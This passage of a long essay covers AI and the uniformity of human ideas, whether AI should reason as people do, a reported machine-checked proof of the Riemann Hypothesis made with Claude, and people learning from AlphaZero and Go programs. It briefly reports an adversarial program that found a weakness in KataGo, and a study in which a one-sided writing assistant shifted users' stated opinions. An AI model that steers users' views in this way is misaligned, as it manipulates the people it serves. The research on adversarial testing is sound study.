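| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain people's own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made people's metaphors more alike. When AI helped only with the explanation, the change in the metaphors was small enough that it could be due to chance. But when Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, AI had made them more alike in both conditions. Help with only the explanation seems to have left people's ideas varied while making their wording more uniform.

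AI models used alone produce even less variety. Dong and Yakura had three models write metaphors while imitating people with each participant's background, and every set the models produced was less varied than every human set. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* likewise found that several models, prompted in several ways, produced strong but similar product ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions with a model tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people do.

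All these results are about texts, and a person who submits a metaphor that AI gave her may still think exactly as she did before. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review the wider evidence and distinguish between language, perspective and reasoning. The evidence is strongest for language. Models learn to predict likely words, which favours common phrasing, and later training to please users can reduce variety further. In one study they describe, Indian participants who wrote about their own culture with AI suggestions produced essays more like those of Americans.

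As evidence that AI can affect people's perspectives, Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. Their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side, so the assistant had influenced at least their stated opinions as well as their text.

The evidence on reasoning is much thinner. Sourati and colleagues rely partly on the brain recordings in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, with their weaknesses, and partly on how models themselves reason. They fear that people will start to treat chatbots' step-by-step style as the only correct way to think. That is possible, but they say long-term studies of people's reasoning are lacking.

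The most direct test I know of is a small 2024 study in which Qinghan Liu and colleagues had some of 61 students use ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. When the students later worked without it, their creativity returned to its earlier level, but their ideas were still more alike than those of students who had never used it, even after a month. This suggests that AI can affect which ideas come to mind, though it doesn't yet show that AI changes how people weigh evidence.

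Other findings suggest that AI can increase variety. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ChatGPT's. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the ideas people then wrote were more varied as a group, though no more creative individually. People saw the AI's ideas alongside other people's, which may be why they didn't simply copy the AI's.

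Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go between 1950 and 2021. After AI systems became better than any human, the professionals made better moves and more often played moves that nobody had tried before. This evidence concerns decisions rather than wording, and it shows that AI can add to what people know how to do. But a new move that increases variety at first can later reduce it if every professional learns to play it.

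### From diversity to preservation

Someone who wants to protect differences in thinking might argue like this:

1. Differences in how people think are valuable.
2. When AI changes how people think, it reduces those differences.
3. So AI should leave people's ways of thinking as they are.

The second premise is true of some uses of AI and false of others, as the metaphor and Go studies show. The conclusion is also too broad, because nearly everyone shares many ordinary habits of thought, and preserving a shared habit doesn't protect any differences. Suppose most people in a town mistake a test's detection rate for their own chance of being ill, so that they all err in the same direction. An assistant that taught some of them to count cases would make the town's thinking more varied.

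The value of diversity is therefore a reason against everybody using the same method, even an ordinary one, and it can be a reason to add new methods. For this reason, Page advises people and organisations to keep several ways of looking at a problem. If the woman learns to count cases and keeps talking to her sister, she has two ways to catch a mistake.

A defender of preservation can fairly reply that teaching each person more methods may still make people more alike. If an assistant teaches everyone the same five methods, each person gains ways to think, but the group loses anything that only one member knew. The harm is greatest for methods that few people use, such as those of a small language community, because they may disappear before anyone has found out what they are good for. This is a good reason to protect rare ways of thinking, but the argument is much weaker for common ones.

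### Independent judgements and varied models

One remedy is for people to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the estimation example, the three people could first write down 80, 100 and 130. If the group then counted the AI's 110 as a fourth estimate, the average would be 105, with a squared error of 25. That is worse than the 11 they would get without AI, but better than the 100 they get by adopting its answer. If they had all guessed too high, at 120, 130 and 140, adding the AI's estimate would have improved their average. Each person could still use the AI's advice for their own decisions.

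Experiments give some support to delaying the use of AI. Dong and Yakura found that most of the variety remained when people thought of their own metaphor first, and they cite other research in which people who started using AI late kept more original ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) proposes a related design that leaves the main creative work to people and limits the model to questions and suggestions. Sourati and colleagues still list delayed use among the remedies that need testing.

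But people may not choose to make a first judgement before using AI. In both the metaphor and story experiments, AI ideas raised the ratings of individual writers' work, so each writer has a reason to accept them, even if all the writers would prefer a more varied collection. Someone responsible for the group, such as a teacher or committee chair, may have to ask for first judgements before anyone opens an assistant.

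Using several models helps only if the models differ. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. Dong and Yakura got a single model close to human variety with a very high randomness setting, but about one word in seven was gibberish. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* proposes better prompts instead, though prompts based on participants' backgrounds were not enough in the metaphor experiment.

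A second source is more useful if it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. If the woman asks two assistants about her result and both take the one-in-a-hundred figure from the same leaflet, their agreement is no evidence that the figure applies to her. Her sister is worse at arithmetic but may be a better second source, because she may remember that their mother had the condition.

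## Whether AI systems should reason as people do

The sister is a useful second source because she doesn't think as the assistant does. An AI system that reasoned unlike any human might catch things that both sisters missed. But if neither of them could follow its reasoning, they might not notice when it went wrong. Some people conclude that AI should reason as people do. Their argument is about the machine's thinking, not the woman's:

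1. People's lives go well only if they can understand and contest the decisions that affect them.
2. They can understand and contest a machine's decisions only if the machine reasons as people do.
3. So AI built for people's wellbeing should reason as people do.

The first premise is too strong. Few drivers understand how engineers time the traffic lights, and this doesn't make their lives worse. The premise is more plausible for decisions that matter a great deal to someone, such as whether she has an operation or goes to prison. Tasioulas's defendant, who can't understand the algorithm that sentences him, seems to lose something even if the sentence is fair.

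The argument then depends on whether only human-like reasoning lets people understand and contest such decisions. People who want human-like machines presumably want them to reason as people do at their best, in steps that others can follow, rather than as people typically do. A machine that reasoned like most of the physicians in Eddy's study would greatly overestimate a woman's risk of breast cancer.

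People's explanations of their choices can leave out what influenced them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why they had chosen a pair, none of them mentioned its position. A machine that reasoned much as people do might also give sensible reasons that had little to do with its decision.

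### Contesting a decision without following it

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers, other than 1 and 8,051, that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. It wouldn't matter if a machine found them by a method no person would use. People can also contest some decisions without knowing how a system reached them. If a bank's system rejects a loan application because it has the wrong income on file, the applicant can correct the figure.

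Someone can also translate a decision into terms people understand. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 telling people what would have changed the result. For example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 might learn that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. That gives her something to dispute or aim for. But several such statements can be true at once, and a bank could pick the one least likely to bring a complaint.

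Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to explaining complicated models after the fact because a simplified explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the model does. If it were always right, it could replace the model. For important decisions, she wants designers to use models that people can understand in the first place.

When people can neither check nor translate an answer, they can still look at how often the system has been right. A good record can justify believing it, as the case for rational deference showed. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on such records in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it's still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. London adds that doctors' theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so he thinks careful testing protects patients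 better than a plausible explanation does. If an explainable system missed 10 cancers in 100 and an opaque one missed 5, choosing the explainable system would leave 5 more people with an undetected cancer.

But a system with a good record can still be dangerous. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma patients were at lower risk. They had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home could have killed some of them. The researchers noticed the mistake because they could read that model's rules. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients, since it might have learned similar mistakes that nobody could see.

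London could reply that a proper trial would test what happens when doctors act on the predictions, not just how well the predictions match old records. That's true, but reading the rules was a cheaper and safer way to find this mistake. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that people could inspect, with about the same accuracy as the best alternatives, so hospitals don't always have to choose between accuracy and explanation.

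Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard criticise London on different grounds. They argue that patients benefit from a system only through what doctors and patients do with its output. A doctor may ignore or misapply good advice that makes no sense to her, so a less accurate system that she understands could lead to better health. This could easily happen, but Buijsman and colleagues found that explanations don't reliably help users, so the sensible response is to test doctors and systems together.

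A more worrying example is KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find its weaknesses, and that program beat it in more than 97 percent of games. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with a similar trick. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones, which a competent human opponent would have noticed. KataGo's results against strong players had not revealed this weakness.

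So a machine that reasons differently from people can fail where people don't expect it to. That is a good reason to search for such failures, but not to make every machine reason as people do, since human reasoning fails too. The demand for reasons people can follow is more convincing where there is no agreed way to score the answer. If an assistant advises the woman to wait six months for another test, she needs to see how it weighed the risk against her worry. It can show her this even if she could never follow how it calculated the risk.

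### Machines to think with

Katherine Collins, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues make a different case for human-like abilities in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024). They want AI systems to be "thought partners" that help people plan, learn and work through problems. They argue that a good partner understands the person, is understandable to her, and shares enough of her understanding of the world for the two to work together.

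One of their examples is a programmer who can't see why her code produces a strange result. The assistant works out which mistaken belief about the programming language would make that result surprising, and corrects the belief. Similarly, a thought partner could infer from the woman's question about treatment that she had taken 90 percent to be her chance of being ill.

To do this, an assistant needs a good model of how people reason, including their mistakes, but it doesn't have to make those mistakes itself. Collins and colleagues want thought partners to make up for human limitations as well as meet human expectations. Their case therefore supports machines that understand human reasoning and can talk in its terms, but it doesn't show that machines should reason as people do.

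Aircraft are a popular example for the view that AI need not reason as people do. Engineers learned from birds but built planes with fixed wings, which outperform birds. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) uses the comparison to ask whether AI also needs to copy its biological model. It recommends human-like understanding where that is useful, such as when people have to interpret a system or work with it, and unfamiliar designs elsewhere.

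That is reasonable, but the comparison makes the choice look easier than it often is. Everyone can tell whether a plane has reached its destination, but people disagree about what makes a criminal sentence or a medical choice good. Unfamiliar reasoning is easiest to accept when there is a strict test of success, and few subjects have a stricter test than mathematics.

### A proof that computers could check

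The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. Primes are whole numbers greater than 1, such as 7 and 13, that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Formally, the hypothesis is that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at negative even numbers and at some numbers whose real part is 1/2.

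The hypothesis also limits how far the primes can stray from a standard estimate of how many there are. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if it is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards:

*|primes up to x − estimate| < √x × ln x ÷ 8π*

Up to a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. The difference is 130, and the formula allows about 550. Computers can confirm the limit for any particular number they can reach, but a proof has to cover every number.

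On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the approach. Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement about a simpler kind of mathematics in 1969, but he relied on a tool from calculus that fails with whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that tool with a long series of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how many the proof needed. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had supplied.

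He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of an ordinary paper. His note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said the number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

A small program, the kernel, checks whether each step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It rejects any step that doesn't, so it doesn't matter how many bad ideas Claude had along the way. Hindustan Times points out that the kernel, unlike an AI model, applies rigid rules, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so using one program to check another's work is less circular than it may seem. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

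People still have to check that the proof proves the right statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could redefine the natural numbers and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In this case, other mathematicians had already written the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so it didn't come from Alpöge or Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes their project.

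The day after the announcement, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified that the statement and the proof were correct. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people had independently built the library and obtained the same proof file. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules of the code compiled, and two comparison tools confirmed that its five main theorems matched the claims made for them. Some further checks were still running on 22 November.

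### What the checkers could not supply

Nobody could yet explain why the proof worked. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* observes that for most of history, mathematicians convinced others of a result by explaining it, because only someone who followed a proof could check it. Lean, which checks proofs by computer, makes it possible to convince others of a result without explaining it.

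International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

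Conrad has a point, since an author normally answers questions about a proof, and Alpöge left much of that work to others. But if he had waited until he understood everything, nobody else could have started checking or explaining the proof. Mathematicians also sometimes have trouble vouching for proofs they wrote themselves. In 2020 Peter Scholze backed a project to check one of his theorems in Lean, and Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he wasn't entirely sure of the proof.

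The announcement also prompted the release of a draft proof of about 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, his former supervisor, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it wasn't fit to submit. Mathematicians can read the draft and argue about its ideas, but nobody has certified it, and readers have since used AI to find possible problems.

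Claude's proof soon became much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary.

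Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page account in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but it's still incomplete. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, he breaks the main argument into 15 steps, and a central idea is to build mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These properties are in tension. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000 unless it is zero or negative.

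On 2 December, Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note that tries to present the core of the argument without the computational detail. As of December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

Within two weeks, people had begun to turn an unreadable proof into explanations, which counts against the claim that people can understand only machines that reason as they do. But Lean can't check an explanation in English. Other people have produced expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages with a lot of help from AI, and according to Root.cz nobody has fully reviewed them yet. An AI system could give a clear and satisfying account that doesn't match the proof, and only a mathematician who understood both would notice.

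Medicine and law have nothing like a Lean kernel, a program that rejects every invalid step in a proof. The woman can't check an assistant's advice that way, so the Riemann proof is a poor guide to how much she should trust reasoning she can't follow.

### Knowing, understanding, making sense and figuring out

In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, the mathematicians Asaf Hadari and Thomas Koberda explain what was missing when the checkers certified the proof. They divide mathematical inquiry into four activities without ranking them.

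- *Knowledge* is the stock of results available to mathematicians, with the arguments and evidence for them.
- *Understanding* is a grasp of how a set of ideas fits together, clear enough for someone to ask good questions about it.
- *Making sense* is fitting new results into the wider subject, which may change the subject. After the discovery of geometries in which parallel lines behave differently, for instance, mathematicians had to revise what they meant by geometry.
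- *Figuring out* is finding the words and concepts that turn a muddle into something people can investigate. Robert Langlands did this in a 17-page letter that began decades of research.

On 21 November mathematicians gained knowledge from a proof that Rubinstein and Holtz are now working to understand. If the proof's methods change how mathematicians think about primes, people will have begun to make sense of the proof, and that could take many years.

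The distinction also helps explain the reaction to an earlier release. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 AI-written manuscripts on nearly 400 families of mathematical problems, many of them open. Hadari and Koberda describe responses ranging from apathy to revulsion, although many mathematicians set up seminars to study the results. There were far too many papers to absorb. Mathematicians had also usually been able to take a paper as evidence that somebody understood the result, but they couldn't assume that with these.

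One critic asked where the conjectures were. Hadari and Koberda agree that the release added many results but comparatively few new questions or concepts. They don't claim this will last, and they see no reason AI couldn't eventually do all four activities better than people.

The ideas behind AI systems' output may also be more familiar than they look. The October release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof relies on many things people had already toyed with but never put together. He thought the full proof was quite different at first glance.

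Hadari and Koberda want some machines to reason much less like people. They propose building separate communities of AI agents that start with different concepts, memories and rules of reasoning, and seeing what mathematics each develops. If very different communities kept arriving at the same concept, that would suggest the concept isn't just a product of human minds or history. If some managed well without it, human mathematicians might have found another way too. A first experiment could have several communities study simple networks of points and lines.

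The proposal has a serious difficulty, which the paper acknowledges. Agents trained on human mathematics may share concepts because they learned them from the same books. Researchers might also fail to recognise a familiar idea in a strange form. Even so, the proposal gives people who care about human understanding a reason not to make every machine think like a human.

### Why people might keep doing mathematics

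If machines could do all the mathematics anyone needed, would there be any reason to go on training human mathematicians? Hadari and Koberda ask readers to imagine that new results lie permanently beyond people, even with AI's help. Their stewardship argument is meant to hold even then:

1. Human flourishing is an end in itself, and it includes developing and using capacities for thought and judgement.
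2. Taking part in intellectual life is an important component of flourishing, even for someone who works out what others already know.
3. Present generations should preserve the conditions in which future people can develop their capacities.
4. People learn to take part through something like an apprenticeship, which each generation has to pass on deliberately.
5. So present generations should sustain human intellectual traditions, including mathematics, even if nobody needs them for new results.

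A hedonist will accept the first two premises only so far as people enjoy thinking. Someone who accepts them fully has a reason to protect intellectual life in general, but that could go on without mathematics. A future person might flourish just as well by studying history or law. Hadari and Koberda could answer that some people would have loved mathematics and found nothing as good. But the same is true of every tradition, and no generation can keep them all going, so the argument needs some way to choose among them.

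The obligation to future generations could also require more or less. Most people would agree that nobody should deliberately destroy the conditions for human mathematics. But university departments could shrink because students and funders lost interest, and asking taxpayers to prevent that is a larger demand, since the money could go to hospitals. Hadari and Koberda say only that people who want to take part should have meaningful opportunities, and they don't insist on keeping today's journals or departments.

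The factual claim about apprenticeship may turn out to be false. Perhaps a curious person in 2100 could learn everything from old books and a patient AI tutor. Hadari and Koberda reply that AI, unlike earlier tools, performs the tasks by which beginners become experts, and that nobody can assume AI would rebuild a tradition once it had died out. This seems a good reason for caution, because keeping a modest community of mathematicians is much easier than starting again.

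The argument therefore supports a lasting, though perhaps small, commitment to human mathematics. It is a reason to protect opportunities for future people, whereas G. A. Cohen's conservatism about existing value is a reason to protect the practice as it now is. It does not limit how machines reason, since people can keep doing mathematics in their own way while machines do it differently.

Chess gives some reason for optimism. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people still play chess and follow human champions. But chess players compete against one another for an audience, while most research mathematicians earn their living by producing new results, so their profession may be less likely to survive if it is no longer needed.

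### Learning from unfamiliar reasoning

Chess and Go can also be used to test whether people can learn from a machine that thinks in unfamiliar ways. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas it used but human players rarely did. They kept only the ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

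Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The table gives the share of puzzles on which they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved by studying examples, without AlphaZero putting its ideas into words. The evidence is limited, because each player solved only about a dozen puzzles in each round and nobody practised without the lessons for comparison. Schut and colleagues had also discarded ideas that the weaker program couldn't learn. So the experiment suggests that people can learn some unfamiliar ideas from a machine, but it can't show how much of AlphaZero's reasoning people could not learn.

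In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In the second game it played a move that surprised professionals, who first thought it was a mistake and later came to admire it. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play that move was about 1 in 10,000.

Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players improved after strong Go programs appeared. They used one such program to score players' moves against the alternatives, simulating 58 billion game patterns. Players' decisions had improved little over the previous decades. After the programs appeared, novel moves also became more strongly associated with good play, so players weren't just experimenting more.

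Players could still have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 professional moves and found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, when the board is most open and memorised moves are easiest to use. Players' choices also came to match the program's more closely. Some of this may be imitation, but memorisation alone soon stops helping a player, because her opponent can answer with a move she hasn't studied.

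Choi and colleagues also found that younger players improved more. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, at 36, and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be something he could not defeat. Many younger professionals now study with Go programs every day.
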